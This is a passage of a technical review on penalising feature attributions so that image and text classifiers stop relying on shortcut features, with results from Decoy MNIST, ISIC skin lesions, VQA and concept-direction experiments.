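The penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 uses the bare gradient, without multiplying it by the input:

$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The annotation $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Ross and colleagues summed over the classes because this made training slightly more stable. The sum also avoids the vanishing gradients of the loss. They shrank the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

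The best-known test in "Right for the Right Reasons" is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square indicates the digit, while in the test images it is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images. On ordinary digits, the same network reached 96%. With a penalty on the gradients inside the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

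In a second test, Ross and colleagues combined 30 measurements of breast tumours with 4 measurements of iris flowers, so that either group could predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In both tests the researchers had planted the misleading features themselves, so marking them took no effort. A third experiment measured how many annotations the method needs. Tiny coloured images followed two rules at once, one about the corners and one about the top row, and the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising attributions to the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included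 annotated images.

### Smoothness, related genes and sparsity

Marking features example by example takes a lot of work, and often nobody knows which features should matter. Erion and colleagues therefore penalised relationships between attributions, which required no marks on individual examples. To train with this penalty, they differentiated expected gradients, which are attributions that average the gradient over paths from many baselines.

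For images, they penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. They trained VGG16, a standard image network, from scratch on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and a smoothness penalty on plain gradients did not achieve this. On clean images, however, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. This fall reflects their choice of $\lambda$, which was the value that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy within 10% of the baseline. When they allowed a loss of only 1%, clean accuracy was 0.925, but the gain under noise was modest and plain gradients gave a similar one. On MNIST, too, the two penalties performed about equally well. Expected gradients thus had an advantage on images mainly when the penalty was strong enough to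 lower clean accuracy considerably.

In the second experiment, Erion and colleagues used the activity of leukaemia patients' genes to predict how their cancer cells would respond to drugs, with data on 218 patients and 145 drugs. They took a graph of gene interactions from a public database and penalised differences between the average attributions of connected genes. They fine-tuned a trained network for five passes through the data, alternating between the task loss and the penalty. Over ten retrainings, the penalised network explained significantly more of the variation in new patients' responses than an unpenalised one ($p=0.002$).

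Erion and colleagues' controls make this result more convincing than the one on images. A random graph with the same number of connections gave no significant gain, so the biological information in the real graph mattered. Neither extra training without the penalty nor the same penalty on plain gradients helped. They also report that the most important genes in the penalised network belonged to about 155 known biological pathways, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty is designed to spread credit among related genes.

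The third experiment used the health survey from the previous section, again with only 100 patients for training, and a penalty that favoured a high Gini coefficient. Over 200 random samples of patients, this penalty gave more accurate and sparser models than standard penalties on the weights. Replacing expected gradients with plain gradients made the predictions significantly worse, as did penalising the sum of the expected gradients' absolute values instead of using their Gini coefficient.

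### Contextual decomposition

Some shortcuts depend on several features together. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalises an attribution called contextual decomposition, which scores a group of features, including the interactions within it. At every layer of the forward pass, the method splits the activation into a sum of two parts, one for what the group contributes and one for everything else. Because the score is computed in the forward pass, training needs no second derivatives. The penalty is the distance between the group's score and a target the user supplies, usually zero.

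Rieger and colleagues' main test used about 21,700 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, a public collection. Around half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, while none of the malignant ones did. An automatic procedure segmented the images by colour and marked the patches. The researchers retrained only the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

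| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The penalty improved on ordinary training by 0.05, but discarding the training images with patches achieved more than half of that gain. The poor result for the gradient penalty is hard to interpret because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

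A test with coloured digits suits contextual decomposition better. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition to penalise the contributions of individual pixels but not those of groups. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty and reached 10%, which is chance, with expected gradients. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut always sits in a corner, all three penalties gave accuracies between 97% and 99%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training.

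The method of Rieger and colleagues can also raise an attribution. Using data on whether defendants would reoffend, they trained the model to give more importance to race and its interactions. The share of black defendants whom the model wrongly classed as likely to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, and for white defendants it fell from 22% to 20%. Removing race from the model's inputs had reduced the share for black defendants only to 44%, because other features differ between the groups.

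Rieger and colleagues also said their method, which uses contextual decomposition, was faster and used less memory than gradient penalties, and reported that expected gradients were too slow to run on the skin images. Erion and colleagues disputed this. They used Rieger and colleagues' published code to train the entire network with each method, in batches of four images, and found that both expected gradients and the gradient penalty ran faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition. They attributed the original result to preprocessing, because Rieger and colleagues had frozen the early layers and computed the decomposition through them once, in advance.

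Rieger and colleagues' own timings on Decoy MNIST, where they trained the whole network, support the objection. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with contextual decomposition, 17.8 with expected gradients and 11.2 with the gradient penalty. Contextual decomposition also used the most memory. It is efficient for a few groups of features when the early layers are frozen, but a smoothness penalty based on it would be impractical because it would need a separate forward pass for every pixel.

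### Boxes around objects

Most of these experiments used small images or planted shortcuts. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues used everyday photographs from the standard PASCAL VOC and MS COCO collections, with a rectangular box marking each object. One photograph can contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and compared four penalties on several attributions, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. For integrated gradients, they used networks without biases, for which the attribution can be computed in a single backward pass.

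They measured localisation in two ways, and a different penalty did best on each. The first measure was the share of positive attribution inside the box. The Energy loss, which rewards this share directly, gave the best trade-off between the share and classification accuracy. The second measure was the overlap between the box and the area with strong attributions, and a penalty on the distance from the mask did best on it. That penalty pushes the model to use the whole box, including the background in its corners. The Energy loss does not, and its attributions focused more closely on the object.

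The results depended heavily on the kind of network. For the Energy loss on pixel attributions in PASCAL VOC, Rao and colleagues report these results:

| Network and attribution | Attribution inside the box | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, gradient times input | 55.8% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-50 without biases, integrated gradients | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, its own attributions | 71.7% | 79.4% |

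B-cos networks compute each output as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image, so the terms of the sum serve as attributions. For ordinary networks, penalties at the final layer worked more reliably than penalties on the pixels. Better localisation usually meant a lower F1, which is unsurprising when the test photographs share the training set's regularities, because a road then helps to identify a car. But some bias-free networks gained both 7.2 percentage points of attribution inside the box and 1.4 points of F1.

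Bounding boxes on just 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 images) were enough to raise the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 points in a B-cos network, while F1 fell by only 0.3. But this share is computed from the same attribution that training optimised, so the increase does not by itself show that the network relies more on the object.

Rao and colleagues got more direct evidence from a version of Waterbirds in which the type of bird always matches the background in training, again annotating 1% of the images. The worst-group accuracy of a B-cos network rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the mask-distance penalty. A gain of almost 13 points is large for so little annotation, but 56.1% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

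### Penalising the worst nearby gradient

All the gradient penalties so far constrain the model only at particular points. A gradient can be close to zero at a training example and large a short distance away, for instance just past the threshold of a ReLU. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient that occurs near each example:

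$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\bigl\|\,m\odot\nabla_xf(x+m\odot\xi)\,\bigr\| .$$

The mask $m$ marks the irrelevant features, $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$ that affects only the marked features. If the maximum of this gradient is $\delta$, moving the marked features by up to $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$, because the output cannot change faster than its steepest slope. Penalizing the gradient only at $x$ does not guarantee this bound.

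Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for real networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the worst, and the second searches for a bad change by gradient ascent. Both can miss the true maximum. The third, Cert-R4, uses interval arithmetic to bound every gradient that could occur in the region, so it always overestimates the maximum. As they write them, the approximations measure how far the gradient changes from its value at $x$. A linear model's gradient never changes, so this quantity would be zero even if the model depended entirely on the shortcut. The penalty therefore also has to cover the gradient's size, as it does in the formula above.

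The main comparison reports worst-group accuracy in percent. It includes an earlier method, IBP-Ex, that limits how much the output itself can change when the irrelevant features vary.

| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | IBP-Ex plus gradient penalty | Gradient-ascent version | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with planted patches | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
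| Film reviews with planted names | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 83.0 | – |
| ISIC skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant photographs | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Ghitu and colleagues report an overall 20% reduction in test errors relative to the best earlier methods. Cert-R4 beat the combined earlier method on all four datasets where they ran both, by six to eight points on three of them and by 0.6 points on ISIC, where results varied by several points between runs. The random-sampling version did best on ISIC, at 78.2%, but it reached only 66.5% on the plant photographs and varied greatly between runs. Cert-R4 was the most consistent, but Ghitu and colleagues did not apply it to their two largest models, BERT and ResNet-18.

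They also damaged the masks on purpose. Enlarging them did the most harm, while shrinking them made little difference. By contrast, Rao and colleagues had found that the Energy loss worked almost as well with boxes 50% too large. The two results are consistent because Ghitu and colleagues' masks mark what the model should ignore, so enlarging them rules out useful features. Rao and colleagues' boxes mark what the model should use, so enlarging them only allows some useless features as well.

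Even an accurate mask covers only the shortcuts people have noticed. Ghitu and colleagues warn that a model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. Rieger and colleagues had found a second shortcut in the ISIC images. By their rough count, 13% of the malignant lesions and 5% of the benign ones had a ruler or similar measuring tool beside them. The network learned to use these tools with or without the penalty on patches.

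### Penalties without annotations

If nobody can mark the irrelevant features, a model's own attributions can suggest candidates. Ross and colleagues proposed training one model, marking the features where its gradients were largest, and training a second model to avoid them. Repeating this produces a series of models that rely on different features, and an expert then chooses among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy that the network reaches on ordinary digits, without any annotations marking the grey squares as irrelevant. Some later models used the squares again.

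*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a similar method that uses a single training run. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify texts as positive or negative. At each step, they multiplied the gradient of the loss by the model's final hidden state to get one score per token, then penalised the squares of the largest quarter of the scores. The method needs no annotation beyond the sentiment labels.

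The models were trained on three of four kinds of text (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested on the fourth. Tweets were by far the hardest. The table shows how much F1 fell between the kinds of text used in training and the tweets, averaged over eight runs.

| Training | Drop in F1 on tweets |
|---|---|
| Attribution penalty alone | 0.244 ± 0.023 |
| Attribution penalty and a consistency loss | 0.244 ± 0.015 |
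| Both losses, with randomly chosen tokens | 0.261 ± 0.020 |
| Consistency loss alone | 0.260 ± 0.028 |

The penalty reduced the drop by about 0.016, less than the typical variation between runs. Four established methods for transfer between domains gave drops of 0.238 to 0.264, and Harkare and colleagues acknowledge that the best of these are statistically indistinguishable from their method. For the three kinds of reviews, the choice of tokens made no consistent difference.

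The weak result is understandable, since the method doesn't separate misleading tokens from useful ones. If a review calls a film "wonderful", the method will probably flag that word. The penalty also uses the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the model fits its training examples. By the final layer, each token's hidden state contains information from the rest of the text, so a score there does not reflect one input word alone.

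### Choosing the strength of the penalty

We normally choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a model that uses the shortcut will score best, so this procedure will favour a $\lambda$ of zero. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the task loss and the penalty are about equal in size. On Decoy MNIST this gave the highest accuracy on test images without the shortcut, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Most of their experiments used $\lambda=1000$. Erion and colleagues applied the same rule to the drug-response data and got $\lambda=100$. These values do not carry over between studies, because the size of the penalty depends on the attribution, the units and the number of features.

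When $\lambda$ is far too high, the task loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than chance. A model that gives the same output for every input has zero gradients, so it satisfies the penalty perfectly. Expected gradients got 10% on the coloured digits because they made the network's prediction constant. The decline can be abrupt. In Erion and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy was 0.925 at $\lambda=0.0001$, 0.85 at $0.001$, and no better than chance at $0.01$, the next value they tried.

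The linear bird classifier shows when a high $\lambda$ does damage. If the penalty covers only the water, any $\lambda$ is harmless, because the body carries the same information and its weight can compensate. If the mask mistakenly covers the body as well, then without weight decay the score for a waterbird shrinks from 1 to $2/(2+\lambda)$. Real networks lie between these cases, since the same weights process the relevant and the irrelevant parts of an image. On ISIC, for example, Ghitu and colleagues found that the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average over groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The resulting network was insensitive to both the patches and the lesions.

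Rao and colleagues trained every configuration with three values of $\lambda$, evaluated every saved version of the network, and kept each one that no other version beat on both classification and localisation. Users can then decide how much classification accuracy to give up for better localisation. Comparisons between penalties are also fairer, because no method wins merely through a lucky setting.

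## Whether the penalty changes what the model uses

When an attribution penalty falls during training, the attributions on the marked features have shrunk, but the model may still use those features. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, and some adjustments lower the penalty without changing any prediction.

### Adding the same function to every logit

In a classifier with several classes, the softmax function turns the logits $s_k$ into probabilities:

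$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. The loss also stays the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

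Take a bird classifier with two logits, $b+2w$ for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", and add $g=-2w$ to both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird logit | $b+2w$ | $b$ |
| Landbird logit | $0$ | $-2w$ |
| Probability of "waterbird" at $b=w=1$ | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Water's gradient times input, waterbird logit | 2 | 0 |

A squared penalty on the correct class's logit falls from 4 to 0 for a waterbird over water. For a landbird over land, $w$ is zero, so the water's score is zero both before and after. The penalty is now zero on all the typical training pictures, but the classifier relies on the water exactly as much as before.

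A network can easily add the same function to every logit by adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer. This doesn't change the task loss, so the task loss doesn't counteract a penalty that favours the change. The argument shows that a penalised network could do this, but not that trained networks do.

We can fix this by penalising a quantity in which $g$ cancels. The simplest is the difference between two logits. The toy classifier's single score in earlier sections was implicitly such a difference. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) test a penalty of this kind called GradMask, alongside Ross and colleagues' penalty on the summed log-probabilities, in which $g$ also cancels. With more than two classes, we can subtract the average logit from the correct one. Probabilities and losses are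 also unaffected by the shift, but their gradients nearly vanish on confidently classified examples. In a test on the image network VGG19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), a common shift strongly distorted heat maps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

Penalising every logit separately gives partial protection. In the example, the water's two scores start at 2 and 0, and the best possible shift makes them 1 and −1. This reduces the sum of their squares from 4 to 2, and the sum cannot fall further unless the classifier uses the water less.

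### Small gradients, remaining dependence

Even with a better choice of output, a model can have a low penalty and still rely on the penalised input. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, fitted a small network to points in a plane and penalised its gradient along the vertical axis, which it was supposed to ignore. At the training points, the decision boundary ran almost vertically, as the penalty required. Elsewhere it curved, so the vertical coordinate still affected predictions. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but weight decay smooths the function in every direction, including useful ones. For Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions, Heo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the dependence that remains when all the gradients at the training points are zero. The bound shrinks only as the functions become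 smoother.

They also measured gradients in networks trained on images that were half handwritten digit and half decoy, where the decoy revealed the label. The typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with a gradient penalty and 6.7, nearly 3,000 times larger, with IBP-Ex, which constrains the output instead of the gradient. But the ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The penalty had shrunk the network's response to both halves of the image. On test images with misleading decoys, the two networks had similarly poor accuracy on their worst digit, at 46.2% and 47.6%. Training with both methods raised this to 95.0%.

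### Guiding one attribution and checking others

If a model relies less on a feature, attributions not used in training should also show the change. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025) checked this on text classifiers in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify snippets of film reviews as positive or negative, with an extra loss that pushed one attribution towards the words human annotators marked as justifying the label.

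Ferreira and colleagues guided one of three attributions: top-layer attention, which is the weights the last layer uses to mix tokens; attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all layers; and gradient times input. The attributions they kept for checking included DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the whole network. In the table, a score is the percentage chance that an attribution ranks a marked token above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 50. The last column gives the average F1 on four other collections of reviews.

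| Guided attribution | Its own score | DecompX score | F1 on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Attention rollout, strict | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Gradient times input, strict | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

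The first three guided models were trained with the usual method, which adds the extra loss to the task loss. Guidance more than doubled top-layer attention's score but did not change DecompX's. Only the top layer had changed, so the layers below it could still mix information from unmarked words into the marked ones, and top-layer attention doesn't show this mixing.

Guidance with rollout or gradient times input failed differently, because it barely changed even the guided attribution. Both attributions cover the whole network, so changing them interferes with classification, and Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the training settings by classification performance. They then minimised the task loss while requiring the extra loss to stay close to the lowest value it could reach by itself. Guiding rollout or gradient times input now changed every other attribution as well, but guiding top-layer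 attention still changed little besides that attention.

These results don't support the usual explanation for why guidance helps on new data. F1 rose slightly in the models whose reliance on the marked words had not measurably changed, mainly because fewer training runs produced models that generalised badly. It fell in the models that relied more on those words. With strict guidance of gradient times input, F1 on full-length film reviews averaged 75.8, compared with 91.0 without guidance, and varied greatly between runs. Agreement with the human annotations also didn't predict which individual models would do well on new data.

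The strict models also did worse on the original kind of data, where F1 fell from 94.4 to between 91 and 92 for rollout and gradient times input. The condition may have been too tight, in which case the drop in performance on new data is weak evidence about whether relying on the marked words is harmful. The study also covers only one pretrained model and one task.

A similar gap appears for images in Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*. They wanted a classifier to use the same parts of an object when the picture is flipped or rotated. Their attribution method, LIMA, divides a picture into regions and repeatedly adds the region that best supports the prediction. The training loss rewards the network when LIMA picks the corresponding regions in a transformed picture. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the overlap between the regions chosen before and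 after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage points.

Jiao and colleagues also compared LIMA with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based attribution that their method does not train on. They measured the share of each attribution that fell inside a box around the object.

| Network | LIMA | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.51 |

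The improvement carried over to Grad-ECLIP partly in the larger network and hardly at all in the smaller one. Jiao and colleagues also report large gains on two faithfulness tests, which track how the prediction changes as LIMA's regions are added to the picture or removed from it. But their loss directly trains the network to be confident when given only a few of those regions, which nearly guarantees high scores on these tests. The behavioural evidence is more modest. Average accuracy on transformed pictures rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network. On ObjectNet, a test set with unusual poses and settings, ViT-B/16 improved from 36.1% to 40.9%, while the best rival method reached 39.1%.

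### Guidance with random marks

If guidance can raise accuracy without changing what the model relies on, the gain must have another source. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) traced it to regularisation, meaning any constraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They studied models that answer questions about pictures. In their benchmark, VQA-CPv2, answer frequencies differ between training and test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. Two published methods, HINT and SCR, train the model's gradients to be larger on regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with useless regions.

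| Regions marked as relevant | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen from human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The marks made no difference. All versions lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% to between 69% and 76%, and Shrestha and colleagues infer that the models were forgetting which answers had been common in training. To test this, they dropped the marks and trained a model to push the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training examples. This model reached 48.9% accuracy. On VQAv2, a benchmark where the answer frequencies stay the same between training and testing, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

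Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, ran the same kind of control on text. They guided the attention of two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, towards either human-marked words or an equal number of random words, chosen from outside the human marks where possible. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, random words often helped as much as human-marked ones, and the gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that models could learn them only by memorising the examples, unguided models soon began to do so, but models with either kind of guidance did not. Spreading attention evenly over all words, which earlier work had found helpful, performed about the same as no guidance.

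The human marks did matter when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a strong shortcut. In part of a training set of 500 film reviews, they changed the punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the opposite pattern. With the shortcut in 25% of the training reviews and the guidance loss that worked best for BERT, the model's F1 was 0.07 without guidance, 0.09 with random words and 0.27 with human-marked words. Even at its best, BERT mostly followed the punctuation. DeBERTa's best result in a similar comparison was 0.73 with human-marked words, against 0.52 with random words and 0.51 without guidance. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so the human marks did more than steer attention away from it. However, random words did slightly better than human-marked words for DeBERTa with one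 guidance loss, and each figure averages only three runs.

Human marks can also help models answer questions about pictures. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied to Shrestha and colleagues with a method that raised accuracy on shifted test data by up to 4.7 points. The gain disappeared when the marks were random. The method penalises gradients on irrelevant regions and aligns the rest with human annotations. It also trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone and to be uncertain when given only irrelevant ones. These two additions alter the input instead of the attribution, so the result is good evidence that human marks help but weaker evidence that attribution penalties do.

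### Corrected maps and generalisation

Viviano and colleagues asked whether models with better attribution maps generalise better. One of their datasets contained chest X-rays with boxes around signs of pneumonia. In training, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had their X-ray taken from one side of the chest (front or back), and the test data reversed this pattern. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the boxes and the largest input gradients.

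| Training | AUC | Overlap with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal activations on an X-ray and on a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled. It generalised best, although its maps matched the boxes slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask's maps matched the boxes best, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospital collections, GradMask raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 and overlap from 0.40 to 0.57. Simply training on images with shuffled surroundings gave a higher AUC, 0.77, but slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to tell whether a model has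 overfitted.

There are good replies to this. The direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the lungs inside the boxes, so a network could ignore everything outside them and still recognise the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the mask, and that they used small samples with severe shifts. When they generated artificial images with the shortcut in a corner outside the mask, networks with better maps also generalised better.

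Overlap with a box also measures plausibility, and Ying and colleagues found that plausible attributions were associated with correct predictions only when the attributions were also faithful. This partly explains the X-ray results, but another finding by Ying's group supports Viviano and colleagues. Ying's group computed several measures of whether a model was right for the right reasons, including whether its answers stayed the same when irrelevant regions were changed. None predicted accuracy on shifted data better than ordinary test accuracy did.

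### Checks that do not depend on the penalty

The most direct check is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Heo and colleagues did this with photographs of plant leaves, where ordinary networks diagnose disease partly from the background. They replaced every background pixel in the test images with the average colour of the training set. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% for an ordinary network, 68.2% with a gradient penalty and 80.1% when they added IBP-Ex.

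Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring such effects on probabilities or accuracy, because adding the same function to every logit distorts deletion effects on a logit as well. In the two-logit example, after the shift, deleting the water leaves the waterbird logit at 1, but the probability of "waterbird" drops from 0.953 to 0.731, which shows that the prediction depends on the water.

A second check is to measure accuracy on groups of test examples in which the shortcut fails. Reporting every group's accuracy is more informative than reporting only the worst. Heo and colleagues report the following accuracies for the ISIC skin lesions, where the shortcut is the coloured patch.

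| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |

The penalty narrowed the gap between benign lesions with and without a patch from 41 points to 32, so the network probably relied on patches less. But accuracy on malignant lesions fell by 16 points. Part of the improvement on benign lesions may therefore come from the network calling more lesions benign, with or without a patch.

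When neither of these checks is possible, a second attribution method is useful, preferably one that works differently from the method used in training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) confirms that developers can even train models to show misleading attributions without losing accuracy. But disagreement between two methods can be hard to interpret. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to Decoy MNIST and measured how much of the decoy square each method highlighted.

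| Attribution | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

The network's accuracy on images with random decoys rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same accuracy it reaches when trained without decoys. Friedrich and colleagues take the last two rows as a sign that the network still uses the decoy, but the remaining highlights are more likely to be errors of Grad-CAM and LIME. SHAP, a popular method that approximates Shapley values, made the opposite error in Herrewijnen and colleagues' punctuation experiment, where guidance clearly changed the predictions but SHAP's explanations did not show the change.

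## Penalties on reliance on an internal concept

A pixel mask can only mark a shortcut that occupies a particular region of the image. The direction from which an X-ray is taken, which misled the pneumonia classifiers in the previous section, affects every pixel, so a mask cannot isolate it. Such a property often corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, because the activations shift in roughly the same way whenever the property changes. Penalising the output's dependence on this direction requires examples with and without the property instead of masks.

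### Earlier penalties on concept directions

*Concept Distillation* (2023) trains a linear classifier to separate activations with a concept from activations without it, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on the absolute cosine of the angle between this direction and the gradient of the loss. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so in a two-class model this penalty, unlike other penalties on the loss gradient, doesn't fade on confidently classified examples. But a network can lower the cosine without becoming less sensitive to the concept, by becoming more sensitive to everything else.

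Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalised the squared derivative of the output along the concept direction. They planted shortcuts in three image datasets by altering some of the training images of one class. A fourth dataset, of celebrity photographs, already contained the shortcut they used, since people with visible collars rarely had blonde hair. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16 on test images that contain the shortcut.

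| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Penalty on pixel gradients | Penalty along the concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter X-rays of hands | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Bit pattern hidden in skin images | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp on photographs | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collars | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The pixel penalty had no effect on the brightness shortcut, for which the mask had to cover the whole image. The concept penalty lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean images by at most two points, but it lowered EfficientNet's by almost five points on the celebrity photographs. The concept penalty's extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer, so it lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

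Dreyer's group froze every layer up to the one where they had measured the direction, so the direction could not change during training. In their November 2026 paper, Fel and colleagues train those layers as well as the later ones, which causes most of the difficulties below.

### One penalty, several attributions

As before, an encoder turns the input into an activation $z$, and a readout $s$ turns $z$ into the number to be explained. Fel and colleagues estimate the concept direction $v$ as a difference of means, scaled to length one:

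$$v=\frac{d}{\|d\|},\qquad d=\mathbb{E}(z\mid\text{concept})-\mathbb{E}(z\mid\text{no concept}).$$

They add $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(z,v)^2]$ to the task loss, where $\nu$ is an attribution for the concept. The table lists five of the attributions they tried. In it, $a=\langle z,v\rangle$ is the activation's coordinate along $v$, $\tilde a$ is the same coordinate for another example, and $\xi$ is noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The last two columns apply to a linear readout, $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+k$.

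| Attribution | Definition | Value for a linear readout | Average of its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$ | $\langle w,v\rangle$ | $\langle w,v\rangle^2$ |
| Gradient times input | $a\,\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$ | $a\,\langle w,v\rangle$ | $\mathbb{E}(a^2)\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$ |
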